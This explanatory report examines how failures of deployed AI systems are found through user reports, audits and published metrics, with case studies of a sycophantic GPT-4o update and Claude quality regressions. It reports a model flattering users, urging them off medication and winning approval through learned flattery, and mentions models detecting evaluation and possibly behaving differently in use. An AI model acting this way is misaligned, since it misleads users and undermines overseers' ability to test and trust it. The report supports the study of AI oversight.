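# User reports, independent audits and published metrics as ways to monitor deployed AI systems

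## Why deployed AI systems go unwatched, and three ways to find their failures

Post-deployment monitoring means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system once people outside the team that built it have begun to use it. The organisation that builds the system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on others is its deployer. One company can be both, but often they are separate. For example, a hospital's electronic records supplier may sell it a program that estimates which patients are likely to get worse. The patients never use the program, but its output affects them, so they are called affected persons. A job applicant whose CV is ranked by a program before any recruiter opens it is also an affected person.

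A large AI company may use software, backed by staff, to scan its deployed systems' outputs for failures. Many other deployments are unmonitored, meaning that no one routinely checks what the system produces, so a failure comes to light only if someone outside complains or goes looking for it.

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field based on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It defines post-deployment as the whole period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not. By this definition, both a clerk who logs complaints and an automatic alarm are monitoring the system.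 The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operational (whether its infrastructure gives steady service), human factors (how people and the system interact), security (whether it is open to attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the rules that apply to it), and large-scale impacts (how it affects people on a wide scale).

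### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test their systems before release, and Rao and colleagues call those tests valuable. But testers work under controlled conditions, mostly with situations they thought of beforehand. They can also miss many failures by chance, because most current AI systems can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Suppose a chatbot has a failure rate of one dangerous answer in every 10,000 uses. A tester who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If the public uses the chatbot a million times a day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

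The public may also use a model differently from its testers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than later users will, and that small differences in the wording of a prompt can shift the results. Real tasks also tend to have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, which makes them difficult to turn into tests. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

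AI products also change after they are tested. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. Other companies also build a developer's model into products the developer never tested. Even if the software stays the same, the people and situations it handles can come to differ from those in its training data, which engineers call drift. A good test result therefore describes one version of a system under the conditions the testers chose.

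### Why nobody is checking

Above all, an unmonitored deployment lacks the automated monitoring that a developer can run on its own service. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this monitoring works. Filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful") screen what users type and what the system returns in real time. Slower, more expensive classifiers then check the interactions that the fast ones flagged. Other software periodically reviews the logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

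Automatic monitors also miss failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The difference was partly because of what the monitors measured. One of them raised an alarm when more than 4% of the calls to a service failed within an hour. A call that returns a fluent but wrong answer still counts as successful by that measure, and Chen and colleagues note that users often reported such invalid outputs. The 38.3% includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers, nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and monitors have had more than two years to improve since the records end, so the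 figure is not an estimate of what users catch today. It also leaves out every failure that nobody recorded.

Other deployed systems may have no such monitor at all, partly because of privacy. To judge whether an answer was right, a person or program has to read the conversation, which may contain a diagnosis or a company's secrets. OpenAI lets approved business customers keep nearly all their content out of the logs it uses to look for abuse, and those customers then become responsible for making sure that their users follow its policies. The leading companies disagree about how far a developer should accommodate customers' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system that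 would send it a narrow safety signal without retaining customers' data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* said the company planned to begin introducing that system in September. The system is designed to spot patterns of misuse, so it could work perfectly and still never find a wrong answer to an honest customer's ordinary question.

Human reviewers also cost money, qualified staff are scarce, and sometimes there are no reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with, according to participants in the NIST workshops. For example, a hospital that scores patients for their risk of readmission has to wait weeks to learn whether a score was right. If nurses act on a high score, they may prevent the readmission that would have confirmed it.

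Hospitals are among the few deployers for which survey figures exist. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after putting them into use, but only 58% said they had done so for all or most. Another 18% did not know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. The question did not distinguish a single check after installation from ongoing monitoring, so the share of hospitals that keep monitoring their models is probably lower than 79%.

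Sometimes the developer cannot see how people use its model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained numerical parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, without any conversation passing through the developer's servers. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Providers that host their own services, by contrast, can track how and why people use them, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a non-profit body's review of 13 providers.

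Long supply chains make failures similarly hard to see, even when nobody downloads the model. One company trains a model, another hosts it, a third builds an application on it, and a bank or a clinic offers the application to the public. The host may see a surge of errors but not what the customer wanted. The clinic may receive a complaint about a letter without knowing which model wrote it. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm, and contracts or privacy law may stop the companies from sharing what they know. Some use happens outside the chain, such as when employees ask an AI service work questions through their personal accounts.

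### What developers say they do

Sidhu and colleagues also read the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and noted which monitoring practices each one described. The counts below come from their results.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
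| Downstream attribution (tracing outputs after they leave the service) | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The six companies with explicit reporting channels are Amazon, Anthropic, the Emirati company G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic gives users an email address for safety issues, and Microsoft requires its product teams to collect user feedback and deal with the problems users raise. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of such channels in the frameworks of Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and xAI. These counts cover only public commitments, so a company whose framework omits a reporting channel may well have one in its products.

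Bug bounties, which are cash rewards for outsiders who find flaws, are more common than ordinary reporting channels. They suit skilled researchers looking for security holes, but are of little use to a tenant whose application a screening program has wrongly rejected, and who has no account with the developer and may not know its name. Partnership on AI likewise found that providers prioritized feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns.

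### Reports, audits and metrics

A health insurer might have a chatbot that tells customers which treatments their policy covers, but no employees who read the conversations. People could still discover the chatbot's mistakes in three ways.

If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she is covered for physiotherapy, and she complains when the bill arrives a month later, her complaint is a user report. A user report is any message in which a user or affected person says the system did something wrong, from a click on a thumbs-down button to a letter to a regulator. Sidhu and colleagues think such reports may be the only way to learn of harms spread thinly over many people, because neither the developer nor the deployer can detect these harms from its own data. Ziosi and colleagues list feedback channels as a source of information on deployed systems, but observe that companies apply such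 practices inconsistently and seldom follow a common standard.

In an independent audit, a party that neither built nor deployed the system examines it against stated questions or criteria. For example, an outside firm might put 1,000 prepared questions to an insurer's chatbot and compare the answers with the policy documents. The insurer may commission the audit, or the law may require it.

Finally, the insurer could announce that customers complained about 40 of the chatbot's 200,000 conversations last quarter. This is a published metric, meaning a figure about performance or failures that the developer or deployer makes public. Few such figures are available for the large general-purpose models. Partnership on AI concludes that the public does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers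 out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the use and impact of models after release were among the most opaque subjects. Changes to the index's criteria and the addition of new companies account for some of the drop, but most of the previously scored developers also did worse.

Four questions help compare the three tools: which failures people can find with each, how soon they can find them, whether the tool yields a failure rate, and who has to act.

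The insurer's customer can find the mistake that cost her money, but she has seen only one conversation in one language, so she can't tell that the chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English. An auditor can find this out by testing both languages. Someone might also find it through aggregation, which means combining many customers' complaints to look for a pattern.

The relevant measure of speed is the detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and its recognition by someone able to fix it. Here the customer took a month to notice the failure because the bill took a month to arrive. An annual audit may take place the day after a failure begins or eleven months later.

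A tool can give a failure rate only if it has a denominator, such as the number of uses, people or miles. The insurer has published one, 200,000 conversations, but dividing the complaints by it gives only a complaint rate, because many people who meet a failure never report it. The 40 complaints would represent 400 failures, or 0.2% of conversations, if one failure in ten led to a complaint, and 4,000, or 2%, if one in a hundred did. To estimate the failure rate, the insurer also needs the reporting rate, the share of failures that users report, which it cannot work out from the complaints alone.

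Each method puts the work on different people. A user report requires a customer to notice the error and report it, and an employee to read the report. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to reduce the burden on end users. An audit requires money and access to the system. A published metric requires the deployer to count its failures. An insurer that reads none of its chatbot's conversations, for example, can count little besides complaints.

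## From failure to report: who notices and who complains

The number of complaints a company receives depends partly on how often its system fails and partly on what people do after each failure. Suppose a doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor tells the patient to take 15 mg of a drug, and the scribe writes 50 mg. Several things have to happen before anyone who could fix the scribe hears about the error.

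Someone has to notice the mistake. The doctor may catch the wrong dose when she reads the draft, or she may skim the note at the end of a long day and sign it. Whoever notices must also attribute the mistake to the AI. If the patient spots the 50 in his visit summary, he will probably assume that the doctor mistyped it, especially if nobody told him about the scribe. He also needs a channel, a way to reach the people responsible for the system. He can phone the clinic, but the receptionist who corrects the dose may have no idea who looks after the software. Finally, someone has to take the trouble to send a report. A doctor with a comment box on her screen and another patient waiting may just correct the number without reporting the mistake.

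A simple formula gives the number of reports to expect:

expected reports = N × f × v × r

Here N is the number of uses, f is the failure rate, v is the chance that someone notices a failure, and r is the chance that a noticed failure leads to a report. For that to happen, the person has to attribute the failure to the AI, find a channel and use it. The reporting rate is v × r. The formula allows at most one report per failure and leaves out reports made when the system did nothing wrong.

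In a hypothetical example, people use a system 1,000,000 times a day and it fails in 0.1% of uses. They notice 20% of the failures and report 1% of those they notice. That makes 1,000 failures a day, of which people notice 200 and report 2. A 1% reporting rate can result without unusual apathy if half the people who notice a failure blame the AI, a fifth of those find a channel for reporting it, and a tenth of those use it (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01).

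Reports can also rise or fall while the failure rate stays the same. If the company adds a prominent button and r rises to 5%, reports rise to ten a day. If an update makes the errors harder to spot and v falls to 10%, reports fall to one a day. Small deployments get few reports. A clinic that uses the same system 1,000 times a day has about one failure a day but would wait 500 days on average for a report.

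### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied user reports at a large US hospital system where doctors could opt in to a scribe made by Abridge. The scribe's app had a box where doctors could comment on the note from a particular appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the physicians wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

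The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses, and vague instructions for tapering off a drug. Another 59 were mostly about things the scribe had left out, including discussions of the risks and benefits of surgery. A further 37 were mainly complaints that the scribe had confused who said what or who was in the room. Some physicians also reported that the scribe had recorded conditions the patient did not have.

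The second-largest group, 67 comments, was about sleep medicine. It appears to reflect a single sleep specialist who commented often, so Dai and colleagues conclude only that the scribe had problems with sleep medicine, not that it was worse there than in other areas. The group remained when they limited each physician to ten comments, which affected five physicians. Some of the feedback they had set aside was not complaints. One group of comments praised the scribe for getting the "s" in "restless legs syndrome" right, and another consisted of the single word "comprehensive".

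The comments are good evidence that the scribe made dangerous kinds of mistakes, but they do not give a failure rate. Dai and colleagues warn that a physician's silence does not show that she had no safety concerns, because physicians may correct errors without reporting them. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose without reporting it protects her own patient but leaves other doctors' patients exposed to the same error.

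The hospital system also sent a survey to everyone who used an AI scribe, including those with other companies' products, and 279 physicians answered its open questions. Some described incorrect vaccination records and invented findings from physical examinations. Others said the scribe saved them from the typos they made when typing and listening at once. Because the survey covered more products, its response can't be compared directly with the comment box's, but it reached physicians who might never have volunteered a comment.

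### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in Nairobi

Feedback was much more plentiful in Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 15 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The clinics used AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and looks for mistakes. It shows a green checkmark if it finds none, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician can open or ignore the bell but has to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing.

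Clinicians could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each response. They rated 12.5% of the responses, and 94.5% of their ratings were thumbs-up.

| | AI scribe (Dai and colleagues) | AI Consult (Korom and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of feedback | Typed comment | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Outputs | 50,123 appointments | 155,450 AI responses |
| Outputs with any feedback | 467 (0.93%) | 19,493 (12.5%) |
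| Outputs with negative feedback | Fewer than 467 (under 0.93%) | 1,069 (0.69%) |

The Kenyan clinicians gave feedback more than 13 times as often, but they gave a thumbs-down to only 0.69% of all responses. The comparison is rough, because one visit could produce several AI responses. Still, it suggests that the buttons mostly collected approval that few people would have bothered to type, and few additional complaints.

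The form of the request explains some of the difference. A click takes less effort than a written comment, and a red pop-up already requires the clinician to stop and respond. A scribe's mistake sits in a note that the doctor can edit, so fixing it is often quicker than describing it. A thumbs-down also gives the developer less information than a comment that the scribe invented a diagnosis, because the thumbs-down could mean that the advice was wrong, late, irrelevant or irritating.

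To encourage its clinicians to use the tool, Penda appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote it at each clinic, coached individuals, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers in resolving red alerts. These efforts may have made clinicians more willing to give ratings, or less willing to give bad ones. About 13% of ratings were thumbs-down in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the tool's instructions, and between 4% and 7% each week after that. The tool probably improved, but clinicians who disliked it may also have stopped rating it.

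Approval was also a poor guide to whether the tool had missed something. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of patient records, including some from visits where the tool ran silently for comparison. They found a clinically meaningful treatment error in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's final treatment response was green. The exact figure is uncertain because reviewers often disagreed with each other and could judge only what the clinician had written down. But a clinician who sees a green checkmark has little reason to look for a mistake, and she cannot give the AI a thumbs-down for missing a drug interaction that she also missed.

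Such omissions may be noticed only after something goes wrong. Penda has a separate system through which any employee can report a safety concern, often after a patient has complained. In ten weeks, staff filed seven reports about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of these cases, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. In one of the three, a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug to a patient in the first three months of pregnancy.

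### What drug side effects show about reporting rates

To measure a reporting rate, researchers have to find failures independently of the reports and then count how many were reported. They have done this many times for the side effects of medicines, which doctors and patients can report to national databases. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found through intensive data collection with the reports that the authorities had received. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

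Even serious reactions usually went unreported. In 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, a median of 85% of cases went unreported. In general-practice studies, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in several hospital studies 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

A recent Swiss study shows where in the chain reports disappear. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious drug reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) found that four hospitals nevertheless sent the authorities an average of only 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. The researchers searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions probably caused by a drug and read 814 patient records, stopping once they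 had confirmed 200 cases. They estimate that the four hospitals have about 500 such admissions a year.

Eighteen reports for 500 admissions is 3.6%, and the true share is probably lower, because the 18 included reactions that did not lead to an admission. Most of these cases got into the records because staff had already noticed the problem and attributed it to a drug. In the formula, v was close to 1 and almost all of the loss was in r. Some of the gap may come from disagreement over what counts, as 28% of the confirmed cases were acute poisonings, which a doctor may not consider side effects. Effort probably also played a part, since the researchers took a median of eight minutes to compile and send each report.

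Hospital staff do not always record the harm they see. The inspector general of the US health department found 299 harmful events among 770 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review. Staff either did not consider them harmful or had no duty to disclose them.

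Patients have their own reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten, patients had not recognised the reaction or did not know that they could report it, or how. In six, patients assumed that only safe drugs reach the market, or that the authorities already knew about any serious reaction. In another six, patients found reporting too much work or forgot about it. Some thought reporting was their doctor's job, and some had heard nothing back after earlier reports. Users of AI products could easily think the same way and see no reason to describe a fault that they assume a large company already knows about.

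New channels can change who reports and what they report. EU rules that took effect from 2012 let patients report side effects directly, and the later growth in the European database seems to have come mainly from non-serious reports by the public, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. Reporting also varies over time. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes how reports rise when a side effect becomes well known, and tend to increase just after a drug's launch and then decline.

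The 6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the reporting rate for AI failures. Rates vary widely even among severe drug reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* includes a Canadian study in which doctors reported 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, and a study at one Australian centre in which they reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Chatbot users have no professional duty to report errors, which should make their rate lower, but reporting is also easier for them, since a thumbs-down takes a second and a drug report takes minutes. The drug studies do show that trained observers with a legal duty to report can still report very few serious failures.

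### Failures that users cannot report

An average v can hide that people often notice some kinds of failure and never notice others. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 daily failures in the earlier example are obvious and 600 are subtle. If people notice half of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, v is still 20%, but every report will be about an obvious failure. A better report button would bring in more reports, but none about the 600 subtle failures.

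People tend to ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so they often cannot tell when a plausible answer is wrong. The physicians who used the scribe could compare its note with their memory of the appointment, but a specialist who reads the note a month later cannot tell that the scribe invented one of the symptoms. A chatbot wrongly told the insurance customer that she was covered for physiotherapy, and she found out when the bill came. If it had wrongly told her that she was not covered, she might have paid for the treatment herself or gone without, and never learned of the mistake.

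Even a customer who can check her own answers cannot see that a system fails one group more often than another, as with the insurer's chatbot that made more mistakes in Spanish. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that individual reports of this kind of harm become meaningful only when someone combines them. They cite a browser extension that the non-profit Mozilla used to collect YouTube users' reports of videos they regretted watching. The combined reports showed that YouTube's recommendations affected non-English speakers most seriously.

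Some people do not know that an AI system was involved. A rejected job applicant may not learn that software screened her application unless a law such as New York City's requires the employer to tell her. She might complain to the personnel department about unfair treatment, but she would blame people rather than the software. People who never open a product also cannot use a report button inside it. In the scribe study, the comment box was in the doctors' app, so the patients whose words the scribe recorded could not use it.

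People are also unlikely to complain about faults they enjoy. In the Kenyan study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went to another provider after their visit, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. They interpret the result as patients responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed, justified or not. A clinic that judged its prescribing by whether patients came back unhappy would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

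Chatbots can similarly please people by agreeing with them, as an update to GPT-4o did in April 2025. Many users objected to that update, but a user whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a genius is unlikely to report a malfunction, though his wife might. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's reporting system could accept reports from users' friends and families. Their sample reports include one from a person whose partner the model keeps calling a "chosen one".

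### What users know that experts do not

Despite these gaps, users have repeatedly found failures that specialists missed. In 2021 Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the way ordinary people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it. Typically, someone posts a suspicious result on social media, others try variations, and together they form and test a theory of what the system is doing. People have exposed biases in search engines, online rating systems and translation software this way.

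Shen and colleagues attribute these successes to two kinds of knowledge. Users have lived experience, such as a cultural background that lets them recognise an insult an outsider would miss. They also have situated knowledge, meaning familiarity with the task or place in which they use the system. An accountant who puts her clients' questions to a chatbot every day tries things a tester would not think of. DeVos and colleagues followed in 2022 with behavioural studies of how users search for harmful behaviour. Participants drew on their own experiences and beliefs, but they were often unsure whether what they had found was harmful, particularly when they did not know what others had seen.

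People inside technology companies describe the same blind spots. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Ten had also tested products within their own teams, and they reported that small groups of developers overlooked problems. One, who worked on language software, said nobody on the development team spoke the language or knew its idioms. Another, who worked on an image service with pictures from all over the world, thought no team could ever cover all the signs and customs in them.

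The practitioners also explained why a single dissenting report can be valuable. When companies pay a crowd of workers to label data, they usually accept the majority's answer and discard the person who keeps disagreeing. One practitioner said that in a search for harmful outputs, that person may be the only one who recognises the harm. If 38 people find a sentence harmless and the 39th knows that it contains a slur, the majority vote will be wrong.

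Some companies hire people with the relevant knowledge instead of waiting for complaints. The practitioner whose team lacked speakers of a language, for example, had started to bring them in. But a company can recruit the right testers only if it already has some idea of where the problem lies. One team that tried to choose testers for an image search service was overwhelmed by the number of possible combinations of identities. An open reporting channel avoids this difficulty because the people who run into a problem are the ones who report it. The best argument for user reports is that they can reveal a failure nobody had thought to look for.

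The evidence that users can find what experts miss comes mainly from successful cases, so it does not show how often they do. Shen and colleagues studied cases that were already prominent on social media, and Deng and colleagues interviewed people who had chosen to work with users. Dai, Raji and colleagues also observe that a fault spreads on social media when it affects many people and makes a funny or shocking post. An error that affects only a small group and needs a long explanation is unlikely to go viral.

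Companies may not listen equally to everyone who reports a problem. Eight of the 12 practitioners told Deng and colleagues that companies would put some users' concerns ahead of others'. One said that if a group of researchers at a major institute and one user at a community college both raised problems, the business side would have to deal with the researchers first. Some people may also be less likely to report at all. In all three drug studies where Costa and colleagues found a link between education and reporting, more educated patients were more likely to report. The people whose experience differs most from the developers' may therefore be among the least likely to report a problem, or to get an answer if they do.

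## Faults that users found after developers' tests had missed them

Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of faults that their tests had missed and users later complained about. These accounts include dates and sometimes the share of traffic involved, which companies rarely disclose. But outsiders cannot check most of the details, and each company had an interest in how readers saw the events.

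### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

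OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes to memory and training data with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

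The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which gave the model prepared tasks before release. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the clicks, preferences and usage of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Neither test specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery was likely to pass.

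Some of the staff who chat with each model before release said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Dai, Raji and colleagues recount that users posted examples online, including some in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI was also watching usage data that weekend, so the complaints may not have been its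 only evidence. It never estimated what share of the answers were sycophantic.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over concerns like those the testers had raised, even if the A/B results looked good.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's system began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

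The routing error affected more people than these percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some users could get several bad answers in a row while others got none.

Anthropic introduced two more bugs in late August. A misconfiguration on 25 August made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write code with obvious syntax errors. The next day, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). They removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed, which exposed a fault in the software that prepares code for Google's chips. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. The same prompt could work once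 and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets about 100 complaints, give or take ten. If a fault spoils 0.8% of requests and one spoiled request in a thousand leads to a complaint, the service gets eight extra complaints a day, which is within the normal variation. If the fault spoils 16% of requests, the service gets 160 extra complaints a day, which would stand out.

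By late August the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. But the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase to that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), spot checks and a trial release to a small group. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. A report sent from inside the product could therefore be more useful than a complaint on social media, because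 it could let an engineer see why the user was unhappy.

Anthropic corrected the misrouting on its own service on 4 September. In a status update on 9 September, part of its *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, and described two bugs as resolved. It then noticed that users were reporting similar problems with an older model, Opus 3, so it undid the token-selection change there too on 12 September.

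### Claude Code gets worse

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the underlying models. The models themselves had not changed.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, the lower setting was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic announced the change inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

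On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

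Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it uses other software. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

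Anthropic's changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic each change affected.

Some users had collected evidence themselves. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She argued that Claude had been reasoning less since February and was quicker to edit code before researching the problem. Ten days before Anthropic published its findings, VentureBeat reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said that one change she blamed only hid the reasoning from view, but agreed that the lower effort setting had probably affected what users saw.

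Laurenzo seems to have been right about much of the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms she described closely match the causes Anthropic found, although not all of her claims have been confirmed. For instance, the three changes cannot explain a decline that began in February, because the earliest dates from March. Cherny had mentioned another change, on 9 February, to how the model decides how much to think, which might explain some of the earlier decline.

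Other popular evidence of Claude Code's faults, which were real, was much weaker. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for invented facts, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy. VentureBeat reported a rebuttal by Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, who pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

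Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

### What made the faults easy or hard to report

The companies seldom say when someone first recognised each fault, so the table below gives the time until the first repair, which is the longest that detection could have taken.

| Fault | Began | First repair | Days | What users could notice |
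|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 | Extravagant praise and agreement |
| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Worse answers, for some people |
| Claude stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 to 8 | Thai or Chinese text, broken code |
| Claude token selection | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 17 | Answers that were good one time and bad the next |
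| Claude Code effort setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Less thorough work |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition |
| Claude Code word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Slightly worse code |

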